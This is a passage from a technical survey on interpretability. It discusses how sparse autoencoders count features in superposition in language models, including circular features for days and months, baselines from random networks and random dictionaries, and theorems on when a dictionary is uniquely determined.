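Dividing a common curve into many arcs can also leave fewer latents for rare features. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, the most common feature was a manifold on which the loss fell very slowly as latents were added, and all other features had a single direction. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Counting latents would then greatly overcount the common feature and miss many of the rare ones. The researchers could not determine whether this happens in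 practice, because they do not know how often real features occur or what shapes they have.

### Days and months in language models

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features by grouping dictionary atoms with similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In three groups from GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 by the two scores for irreducibility. The circles usually appeared in the directions with the second and third greatest variance. The direction with the greatest variance corresponded to intensity, which changed the radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone and needs at least three dimensions.

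To test whether networks use such circles, the researchers gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the five directions of greatest variance to a circle. They moved the point for the starting day or month to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day or month.

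They also placed points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and concluded from the model's answers that it encodes the day in the angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" produced points shifted towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle can represent times between the seven named days.

This is good evidence that a plane is enough for calendar arithmetic in these two models, but it does not show that every circle has a use. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, yet it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multidimensional features and could not say whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them.

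### Counting characters in a line

Some curves can be described equally well as one feature or as many. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains and compare this with the usual line length. A linear probe predicted the character count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.

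The researchers also used a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs several layers at once. Ten of its latents responded to different, overlapping ranges of the character count, with two or three active at a time. Reconstructions from these ten followed the curve closely, apart from slight kinks near the latents' directions. An analyst could therefore report either one feature or ten in the same six dimensions, and ten would be about 1.7 per dimension. Treating each possible character count as a separate feature would give 150, or 25 per dimension. But probes for the exact count were typically off by about five characters, so the activations may not distinguish 150 values reliably.

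Replacing the activations in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the subspace greatly increased the loss where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. These interventions show that the model uses the subspace, but they do not show whether the curve or the ten latents are the better description, because both describe nearly the same activations.

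Treating the curve as one feature does give a simpler account of the next step. Some attention heads transform the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The resulting attention scores are high when the line is nearly full. Gurnee and colleagues could also describe this as many interactions between latents, but they consider the extra complexity a drawback of the discrete description. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one feature, but it doesn't prove that the network has only one.

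The ten latents were less arbitrary than the tiling calculation might suggest. Crosscoders of different sizes found latents with very similar ranges, which Gurnee and colleagues call "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line fixes where the ranges begin, whereas a circle has no starting point. Some splitting still occurred, so the number of latents was not completely stable. Three latents covered roughly the same 20 to 45 characters but responded differently to the line width.

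### Atoms per manifold

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested how compactly dictionaries represent curves and surfaces in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they repeatedly added the latent that explained the most remaining variance. If a compact group of latents represented the manifold, the explained variance should level off once the number of latents matched the manifold's dimensions. On average across manifolds and types of autoencoder, it levelled off only well beyond that number.

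Individual latents responded to parts of a manifold. On the manifold for calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In *capture*, a small fixed group of atoms spans the manifold and fires together everywhere on it. In *shattering*, almost separate sets of atoms cover different parts. In *dilution*, the sets overlap heavily, but no small group is enough to span the manifold. They classify the Llama dictionaries as cases of dilution.

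In artificial data with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, a TopK autoencoder captured the manifolds best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with many more, they were diluted. The number of latents per manifold therefore depends partly on this training setting.

Grouping the atoms and counting groups could remove this dependence, but the count would then depend on the grouping rule. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping atoms that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that this rule failed to separate atoms for colours, days and temperature, while grouping by statistics on which atoms fire together succeeded. Atoms for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, so grouping by direction can split them unless atoms in between link them. Bhalla and colleagues' comparison used only three atoms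 for each of the three manifolds, so it does not show which rule is better in general.

### Circles from correlated words

A circle can also arise when a network compresses many one-dimensional features. Elhage and colleagues had found that toy models place correlated features close together when there is too little room to keep them perpendicular. With even less room, the models represent only the features' main shared direction of variation. Prieto and colleagues argue that this kind of compression explains the month circle.

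In Prieto and colleagues' word-list model, each month's name is a separate feature. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, so the correlations follow the calendar. An autoencoder compressed 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions, and its twelve month directions formed a circle when plotted in the two dimensions in which they varied most. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two month directions were perpendicular. On this account, the months are twelve features in superposition.

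But this result does not support a count of six features per dimension. A linear decoder could recover the twelve months this well from a plane only if their occurrences varied in about two independent ways, which is unlikely for twelve words. The months probably also vary along dimensions that the plot doesn't show, so the number of months the decoder can recover per dimension may be much closer to one.

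Prieto and colleagues also accept that some circles have another origin. They distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which represent a quantity such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. They trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network could not have learned a map from correlations between cities, yet a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The full network was 98% accurate. Accuracy was 93% when only the two coordinates were kept and 22% when they were removed.

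The proposed test is whether a shape matches the correlations in the data. This works for the city network but not for months in a language model. Neighbouring months occur together in text, and calendar arithmetic depends on their order, so both accounts predict the same circle.

Most of Engels and colleagues' interventions fit both accounts too. Moving a point around the plane changes its inner products with all twelve month directions, so a later layer with twelve separate detectors could respond much like one that reads an angle. Changing the radius rescales these inner products but leaves the same one largest. A point between Monday and Tuesday could be an intermediate time or a mixture of a strong Monday feature and a weaker Tuesday feature. A more informative result is that the models could still do the arithmetic when the researchers held the rest of the activation vector at its average.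 This favours a two-dimensional value for that task, but the months may still have separate features that other tasks use.

Several experiments could separate the accounts more clearly:

- **Two months at once.** On a perfect circle, January and March add up to a longer vector pointing at February. If a decoder can recover both months from one activation vector without confusing them with February, the months have more room than a plane.
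- **Different correlations.** Researchers could train a model on text in which all pairs of months occur together equally often but calendar questions still depend on their order. A circle that survived could not come from the correlations between month names.
- **More width.** In the word-list model, the month directions became nearly perpendicular as the layer grew, and the circle disappeared. A circle that the network needs for arithmetic should be more likely to remain.

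An analyst would still have to decide whether a feature can have several dimensions, even if these experiments settled where a circle came from. Bhalla and colleagues add up the dimensions that each manifold occupies, rather than counting arcs or months, and define superposition as occurring when the total exceeds the layer's width. The ideal month circle then adds two dimensions to the total, whether a dictionary covers it with 12 atoms or 315. For noisy curves, the analyst must still choose how much variance the counted dimensions may leave out. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance in Claude's average activations for different character counts, but only 82% of the variance in the directions of the probes that predict those counts.

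## Dictionaries from untrained networks and random directions

Every language-model dictionary discussed so far came from a trained network. If an untrained network with the same architecture gave a similar dictionary and a similar count, the count alone would not be evidence of anything the network had learned. The untrained network would serve as a null model, a comparison case that keeps every part of a measurement except the one being tested. To test whether a superposition count reflects training, an analyst keeps the architecture, the text and the dictionary method, but replaces the learned weights with random ones. The analyst can also test whether the count reflects what the dictionary learned, by keeping the trained network and randomising the dictionary's directions.

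### Superposition without training

An untrained network can have a lot of superposition. Suppose a language model has a residual stream of width 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and each token has a random embedding vector of length 1. Before the first layer, the residual stream contains only the embedding of the current token. Random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so even among 50,000 of them, probably no two have a cosine above 0.3. A ReLU decoder can therefore take the inner product with a token's direction, subtract 0.5, set negative results to zero and double the rest. This gives 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. The directions overlap and one decoder reads every value exactly, so the packing degree is 50,000/512, or about 98.

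A dictionary with one latent per token would also reconstruct these activations perfectly. Each latent's share of the total activation would then equal its token's share of the text, so F would be the exponential of the entropy of the token frequencies. If all tokens were equally common, ψ would be 98. If their frequencies followed Zipf's law, with the nth most common token 1/n as frequent as the most common one, F would be about 1,900 and ψ about 3.8.

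These values depend on the vocabulary, the text and the layer's width, but not on anything the network has learned. Training the embeddings wouldn't change ψ, as long as they kept equal lengths and the dictionary kept one latent per token. Later layers combine information from several tokens, so their counts are harder to predict and have to be measured.

### Five versions of the same network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on five versions of each of several Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

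| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | trained | random, at the trained scale |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | random, at the trained scale | random, at the trained scale |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Noise control | a new random vector at every occurrence | trained |

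The researchers made the re-randomised versions by drawing each weight matrix from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. This removes the learned structure but keeps the weights' overall size, which can affect how activations grow from layer to layer. In the noise control, a word has a different embedding each time it occurs, so the network receives no consistent input for it.

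The dictionaries came from TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. To score the dictionaries, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each and had a language model describe when each latent was active. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked and had it use the description to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activated the latent.

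In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, interpretability scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The randomised networks' reconstruction quality was also generally much closer to that of the trained network than to that of the noise control. The re-randomised versions resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 version did, perhaps because their weights had the same scale as the trained weights. The similarity was weaker in small models, where random networks had relatively low interpretability scores.

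Changing the dictionary's settings did not remove the effect. On Pythia-160M, the researchers tried dictionaries with 16 to 128 times as many latents as dimensions, and the versions kept their relative order. On the one-billion-parameter model, they also trained autoencoders with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. These explained much less variance than the standard ones but had similar interpretability scores. ψ cannot exceed 2 for the small dictionary or 64 for the standard one, so an analyst can learn little from interpretability scores about which count to believe.

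These results show that a random network's latents can often have clear descriptions and reconstruct the activations well, which undermines the common argument for trusting a count because its latents do both. But the results don't show that trained and random networks have the same ψ. All the dictionaries for a given model had the same size and number of active latents by design. ψ depends on how evenly the latents share the activation, which can differ between dictionaries even when their size, sparsity and reconstruction quality match.

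### Latents for single tokens

The latents of random networks were easy to describe partly because many responded to a single token. In layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. A latent from a re-randomised version responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

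To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the texts on which a latent was most active, added up its activation for each distinct token, and computed the entropy of the tokens' shares of the total. The entropy is zero for a latent that responds to one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained networks, the average entropy increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, it was usually lower and did not increase this way.

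Entropy was consistently high in the noise control, whose latents responded to many different tokens without any pattern that the descriptions could capture, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. The trained networks differed in having some latents that responded to many tokens and also had accurate descriptions. In random networks, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions.

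An analyst could use this to count single-token latents and broader ones separately, but would need to choose a cut-off because entropy varies continuously. Discarding the single-token latents would be a mistake, because a trained network may also need to represent individual words.

### Structure from the text or from the layers

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for the similarity between trained and random networks. One is that the text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. The other is that random layers strengthen or even create this structure.

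For a linear layer, the first explanation holds for the same reason as when an analyst stretches the coordinates, because multiplying by a random weight matrix changes the feature directions but not the feature values. If the matrix is square and invertible and the input has more features than the layer has dimensions, the output will too.

To test the effect of a nonlinearity, Heap and colleagues built a toy model with three sparse features in two dimensions. They drew 10,000 samples from a distribution in which most values are small and a few are very large, then used a random matrix to project each sample's three values onto a plane. Because one value was often much larger than the other two, many of the points lay near one of three lines, forming arms that extended from a centre. After the points passed through a random two-layer ReLU network, the arms were still visible, with fewer points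 between them.

The survival of the arms is expected, because a ReLU network without biases satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x) for every positive c. It therefore maps each ray from the origin onto another ray or to zero. This doesn't explain why the gaps became clearer, and the picture comes from a single example.

A larger experiment gave more support to the second explanation. The researchers placed 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed the vectors through a random two-layer network. They also passed Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread through it. Before this step, autoencoders needed much less activity to reconstruct the vectors made from features than the noise. Afterwards, the difference was small. The random network seemed to produce activations with a fairly sparse description even from noise.

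GloVe vectors, which represent words according to which other words appear near them in text, also had a somewhat sparser description than matching Gaussian noise, but the gap was smaller than in the artificial data. A random network again made both the vectors and the noise easier to reconstruct sparsely.

However, we may not be able to tell from these small networks which explanation matters more in a transformer. If the layers created much of the structure, noise should become easier to reconstruct as it passes through them. Reconstruction errors instead tended to rise from layer to layer in the noise control, though they tended to fall in the other versions. This favours the first explanation, but only weakly, because the noise control used trained weights that had never encountered such inputs. A network with both random weights and noise embeddings would be a better test, since neither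 the text nor training could supply the structure in its activations. Heap and colleagues did not include this combination, and they leave open which explanation matters more.

If the first explanation is right, much of the superposition measured in a network may come from the data. The text would determine the number of sparse features, the architecture would determine the number of dimensions, and any layer that didn't lose too much information would give a similar ratio of features to dimensions. The untrained embeddings above are a clear example. Data can also have an overcomplete sparse description without passing through an artificial network. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used the sparse structure of natural images to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

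Training can still affect how much of the data's structure a layer represents. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, a network trained on dense inputs kept only the two most important of five features. A random projection of the same inputs would have kept a direction for all five, although no decoder could have recovered them all accurately. The data limit which features a network can represent but don't determine which ones it keeps or how well a decoder can recover them.

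### Cases where training makes a clear difference

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found lower interpretability scores for a random network than for a trained one in one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, because their random networks also scored lower than trained ones in small models.

The difference is larger for chess. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, trained dictionaries on a transformer that had learned to continue records of chess games. Such a network can represent where the pieces are, which the records do not state directly. The researchers measured coverage, which is how well individual latents identify properties of the board, and board reconstruction, which is how well selected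 latents recover the board in new games. Shi and colleagues report the results.

| Source of the readout | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionary, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful concepts in a board game need not be rare, while many concepts in language are. Another likely reason is that the tests measure different things. Their own interpretability score is high for any latent with a predictable pattern, including one that responds only to "Stark", while the chess test checks for particular facts that a network must work out from the moves.

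Even this test needs to control for information that is available without learning. In one early layer, board reconstruction scored 0.52, although probes found little information about the board there. Excluding pieces still on their starting squares lowered the score to 0.01. A linear probe on a random network scored 0.89 at detecting whether a player could still castle, because castling rights are related to the move number and how the game is written down.

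The chess results are strong evidence that training changes what a dictionary contains, but they don't show that it changes how much superposition there is. The dictionary for the random network could have had as many effective features as the one for the trained network, with each feature representing a move or part of the notation instead of a board position.

### Gaussian noise as a baseline

A simpler null model dispenses with both the network and the text and trains the dictionary on Gaussian noise. Noise with equal variance in every direction has no structure for a dictionary to find, so the only way to reduce the error is to cover the space more densely. The difficulty of doing this grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With one active atom per input, the number of atoms needed to reach a small relative squared error e grows roughly in proportion to

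e^(−(m − 1)/2)

Halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many atoms in two dimensions, in line with the circle calculation above, and about 23 times as many in ten. Allowing several active atoms makes the task easier, but widening the dictionary should still help much less than it would if the data had sparse structure.

Gao and colleagues found that a dictionary's error fell much more slowly with its width on Gaussian data than on GPT-2 activations. This is evidence that the activations have structure a dictionary can use. It doesn't show that the network learned this structure, because a random network's activations could also inherit it from the text.

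The Gaussian case also shows that a high ψ could mean either that a layer represents many features or that its activations have little sparse structure. In noise that is the same in every direction, well-spread atoms should all be used about equally, so F would be close to the number of latents and ψ close to its maximum, n/m. For a layer of width 512 and a dictionary with 32,768 latents, that maximum is 64, compared with about 11 for the Pythia-70M layer that Bereska and colleagues measured with a dictionary of this size. A strong sparsity penalty could lower the value for noise by leaving some latents inactive. Still, an analyst would have to look at reconstruction error and how it changes with dictionary width to tell a layer with many features from one with little sparse structure.

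### Learning the wrong directions

A dictionary can have as many directions as there are true features and still match almost none of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with artificial activations made from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Each autoencoder had exactly 3,200 latents and a matching sparsity target.

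When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. An ordinary TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. One of the three was BatchTopK, which chooses the most active latents across a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input separately. Only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any of BatchTopK's atoms. If its latents had roughly equal shares of the activation, ψ would be 32, the correct value for these data, even though nearly all the directions were wrong.

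Real features probably differ in frequency, so the researchers also tried a version in which some features were far more common than others. All four autoencoders now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. The features in both versions were independent of one another, which makes the test simpler than a real network.

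### Random directions in a real network

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether learned directions matter in a language model by training autoencoders under three separate restrictions. The first fixed the decoder directions at random values. The second let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. The third fixed the encoder directions, which largely determine when each latent is active. The autoencoder could still learn everything else.

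The main experiments used dictionaries of 73,728 latents on the 2,304-dimensional activations of layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers measured reconstruction and tested whether a single latent could identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. They also tested whether changing latents could edit one fact without affecting others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents on average.

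| Dictionary | Explained variance | Concept from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline figures compare the restricted dictionaries with fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), identifying concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures make the restricted dictionaries look better than any one of them was, because the 0.69 comes from the fixed decoder and the 0.73 from the decoder that could move. The fixed decoder was much worse at reconstruction and editing. Full training had a statistically significant advantage in explained variance in all 30 comparisons across layers, networks and types of autoencoder, and in about two-thirds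 of the comparisons for each of the other two tests in the table.

The decoder that stayed near its random start is also a weaker null model than it sounds. Take a random direction r and a feature direction w that is perpendicular to it. The vector

0.8r + 0.6w

has a cosine of 0.8 with r, so the restriction allows it, but it also has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. In 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. A decoder direction can therefore learn a great deal about a feature while remaining close to its starting point. The encoder has no such restriction and can learn to detect the feature precisely, which may be why the latents were easy to describe.

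Korznikov and colleagues argue that the allowed directions almost certainly exclude any particular feature direction. That is true if a latent must have a cosine of at least 0.8 with the feature, but less alignment may be enough for the tests. When they raised the required similarity between each latent and its random starting direction to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68. Even then, a latent could have a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, well above chance.

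For measures of overlap, the consequences of a random decoder are easier to work out. If n directions are uniformly random in m dimensions, each squared cosine is 1/m on average, so the capacity of each direction is about

1 / (1 + (n − 1)/m)

For the Gemma dictionary, the formula gives a capacity of 0.03, whatever the network has learned. The ratio n/m is 32, which is also fixed in advance. Calculating either number from a fixed random decoder would measure only the dictionary's size. For a trained dictionary, 0.03 serves as a baseline, and capacities close to it would not be evidence of a learned arrangement of directions.

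ψ is different because it depends on the latents' activations, which the encoder can still learn to control. A random decoder could have the same ψ as a trained one or a different value, and the scores above don't tell us which.

One test showed a clear benefit from learned directions. Makelov and colleagues tried to change which name GPT-2 Small predicts in their two-name sentences by editing only a few latents. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder with a fixed random decoder did markedly worse on this test than trained ones. A random dictionary may be able to represent a change as a sum of many atoms, but editing only a few latents requires a few atoms that point in useful directions. This result comes from one task in a small network. It shows that learned directions are better for this kind of control, but it doesn't show that the number of learned directions equals the number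 of features.

### A null value for ψ

No published measurement of ψ for an untrained language model appears to exist, so it is hard to tell how much of Pythia-70M's value of about 11 is due to training. The value of 3.8 for random embeddings is not a suitable baseline because it is based on idealised word frequencies and applies before the first layer.

A useful null value for ψ would come from the same layer, text and dictionary method as the trained network's value. The analyst would randomise the network several times, train a new dictionary on each version, and compute the mean and spread of ψ. Re-randomised weights at the trained scale would be a good starting point, because a fixed sparsity penalty has a different effect when the activations are larger or smaller. The initial weights would give a second baseline, closer to an untrained network. The dictionaries should also reconstruct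 the activations about equally well, or ψ may differ because one leaves more unexplained.

If the trained value were well above the spread of null values, that would be evidence that training had increased the number of effective features found with those settings. If it were similar to the null values, the count alone would show no effect of training, but the network could still have learned something. For example, training could replace 2,000 single-token features with 2,000 more abstract ones that have the same shares of activation, which would leave ψ unchanged. Subtracting the null value from the trained value would therefore not give the number of learned features.

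The value could also be lower for the trained network, which may keep only the information that helps with its task, whereas a random network has not been optimised to discard anything. Bereska and colleagues observed a drop while training a small network to add numbers modulo 53. The number of effective features fell sharply when the network, which had at first memorised its training examples, began to solve new ones, although the task had not changed. This result comes from one small network and is not a comparison with random weights, but it is evidence that the count does not depend on the data alone.

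The missing comparison should be fairly easy to make for Pythia, because its developers have published the initial and trained weights. Applying the original dictionary recipe to both would give a first null value for the measurement.

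## When the activations alone determine the dictionary

Counts of features disagree partly because several dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, though under some conditions only one can. A dictionary is identifiable if every other dictionary that fits the data differs from it only in the order, sign or scale of its atoms. Identifiability would satisfy uniqueness, the first of Leask and colleagues' conditions for a canonical basis, and an analyst could establish it without studying what the network does with the activations.

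### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose the analyst knows the dictionary D and wants the code z, the list of latent values that gives h = Dz. When D has more atoms than dimensions, many codes give the same h, but perhaps only one of them is sparse. Whether the sparse code is unique depends on the spark of D, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent.

If two codes z and z′ each use at most k atoms and give the same h, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ uses at most 2k atoms. When 2k is smaller than the spark, those atoms are linearly independent, so z = z′. Therefore, if a code for h uses fewer atoms than half the spark, every other code for h uses more atoms.

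Three unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have a spark of 3, since any two are independent but all three add up to zero. Codes with one active atom are unique, but codes with two are not, because w₁ + w₂ = −w₃. If latents can't be negative, as in a ReLU autoencoder, each point in the plane has only one code that uses at most two atoms. The three vectors divide the plane into wedges, and the code uses the atoms along the edges of the point's wedge.

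In m dimensions, any m + 1 atoms are dependent, so the spark is at most m + 1. Random directions reach this limit however many there are. With 32,768 random atoms in a layer of width 512, any code with up to 256 active atoms would be unique. A learned dictionary can have a much lower spark. One with atoms for blue, for square and for blue squares has a spark of 3, because the blue-square atom is a weighted sum of the other two.

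### Unique dictionaries

Usually the analyst has to find both the dictionary and the codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that this problem can also have a unique solution. Suppose the activations are h = Wf, with d feature directions and k active features per input. The theorem requires that the spark of W is greater than 2k, and that every possible set of k features is active together on k + 1 inputs, with values drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, any dictionary of d atoms that reconstructs every input from at most k atoms is the same as W, up to the order and scale of the atoms.

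The case k = 2 shows why. Inputs with the same two active features lie in a plane, so three random inputs from that plane are linearly dependent, while three from different planes are not. We can therefore identify the planes from the data. Two planes that share a feature intersect along that feature's direction, which gives us the feature directions.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein had proved a similar theorem in 2006, but they also placed conditions on the rival dictionary and its codes. Hillar and Sommer removed those conditions.

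For 32,768 atoms with 32 active at a time, the condition requires more than 10¹¹⁰ inputs. That many inputs are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which dictionary learning succeeded with less data than their bounds require. Still, no text corpus could meet the condition as stated, and many features never occur together.

### The number of active atoms chooses the basis

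For the coloured shapes, whether the activations alone determine the dictionary depends on k, the number of active atoms per input. When k = 1, the theorem requires only one input per atom and no two parallel directions. The nine combinations of colour and shape satisfy this, so they form the only nine-atom dictionary that reconstructs the data with k = 1. The six axes for colours and shapes need k = 2, and they fail two of the conditions that Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein used.

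| Condition for k = 2 | Six axes |
|---|---|
| Any four atoms are independent | met |
| Each input has exactly two active atoms | met |
| Every pair of atoms is active together on at least three inputs | not met: no input has two colours or two shapes |
| Three inputs with the same active pair span a plane | not met: all blue squares have identical activations |
| Three inputs with different active pairs span three dimensions | met |

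Failing these conditions doesn't prove that the six axes have a rival, but in this case they have infinitely many. Adding any vector t to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions leaves every sum unchanged, since

(u + t) + (v − t) = u + v

If t is the direction for squares, the atom for squares becomes zero and the analyst can drop it. That leaves five atoms: three for squares, one per colour, and two for the changes from square to circle and from square to triangle. This dictionary is also exact, with fewer atoms than the six axes. Fewer of them are active on average (1.67 instead of 2), but the L1 penalty is higher (2.36λ instead of 2λ). The same activations therefore allow exact dictionaries with a ψ of 0.83, 1 or 1.5.

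More varied data would remove the ambiguity among dictionaries with six atoms. Suppose the brightness of the colour and the size of the shape vary independently, and the activations along the two axes vary with them. The inputs then fill parts of nine planes, one for each combination. With k = 2, each plane must contain at least two atoms of any exact dictionary, so the number of atoms in each plane, added over the nine planes, must be at least 18. An axis adds three to this total because it lies in three of the planes, while any other direction adds at most one. Six atoms can therefore reach 18 only if all six are axes, even though some pairs of features never occur together.

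Even so, the axes are unique only among dictionaries with six atoms. If the analyst also allows atoms for the nine combinations, an input with brightness a and a smaller size b has the exact code

au + bv = (a − b)u + √2·b·(u + v)/√2

This still uses two atoms, but the penalty falls from (a + b)λ to about (a + 0.41b)λ. An autoencoder with one ReLU layer could only approximate these codes, but the loss would still favour them.

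### Leaving the size and sparsity open

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a uniqueness theorem that compares dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities. The theorem assumes a dictionary of d atoms, with at most K active on any input. The dictionary must satisfy a stronger version of the spark condition, under which combinations of up to 2K atoms can't come close to cancelling. The data must also include, for every set of K atoms, inputs on which exactly those atoms are active, with values too varied to fit into finitely many smaller subspaces.

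If these conditions hold, no other exact dictionary that meets the same cancellation condition can use fewer than K atoms per input, whatever its size. Any dictionary with fewer atoms must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. The same data also cannot have two such rich dictionaries, because applying the theorem to one would rule out the other. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose K in advance, so this uniqueness is much stronger than what a theorem for fixed k provides.

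However, a unique dictionary need not be atomic in Leask and colleagues' sense. For the original coloured shapes, the nine combinations meet all of the theorem's conditions with K = 1. The six axes fail the richness condition because the two values never vary. The dictionary identified by the theorem would therefore have an atom for blue squares rather than separate atoms for blue and square.

Peng and colleagues say that their theorem does not prove that real networks have such atoms, but they derive predictions from it. If the atoms exist, a dictionary that is too small should still recover the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should keep them. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on the outputs of two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary,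 at a cosine of 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the directions of greatest variance.

They also found that broad latents can return after splitting. One latent's ability to detect words beginning with "a" declined as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The decline disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest ones, so it probably came from too strict a limit on the number of active latents. The theory requires this limit to match the true K, which nobody knows for a language model.

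These results are good evidence that dictionaries have a stable core, at least for text embeddings, but weaker evidence that the core consists of atoms. If atom frequencies follow a power law with exponent 2, the number of recovered atoms that the theorem guarantees grows only with the square root of dictionary size, so the theorem does not predict a figure as high as 70%. Stable composites, such as the combinations of colour and shape, would also pass the test.

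Hierarchies weaken the uniqueness in a way that matters for measuring overlap. If feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is, then for any λ ≥ 0 (here just a number, not the penalty),

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = (f₁ + λf₂)w₁ + f₂(w₂ − λw₁)

Both descriptions have two latents that are active on the same inputs, so Peng and colleagues treat the descriptions as equivalent. But if w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, the atoms on the right overlap whenever λ is above zero, much as they do after absorption. So the data can determine how many features there are and when each is active, but not how much their directions overlap.

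### What autoencoders recover

Even if only one dictionary fits the data, an autoencoder may not find it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies autoencoders that use the same weights for encoding and decoding, on features that vary independently. It concludes that such an autoencoder fully recovers the features only when they are extremely sparse.

One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The first has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. If the features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activations are (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder with exactly the right directions outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third disappears. This can't happen when only one feature is active at a time, which becomes typical as features become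 rarer. In a simulation with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer features when the features were rarer.

In this example, the dictionary is correct and only the latents' values are wrong. An analyst would compute capacities correctly but get a distorted ψ, because ψ depends on those values.

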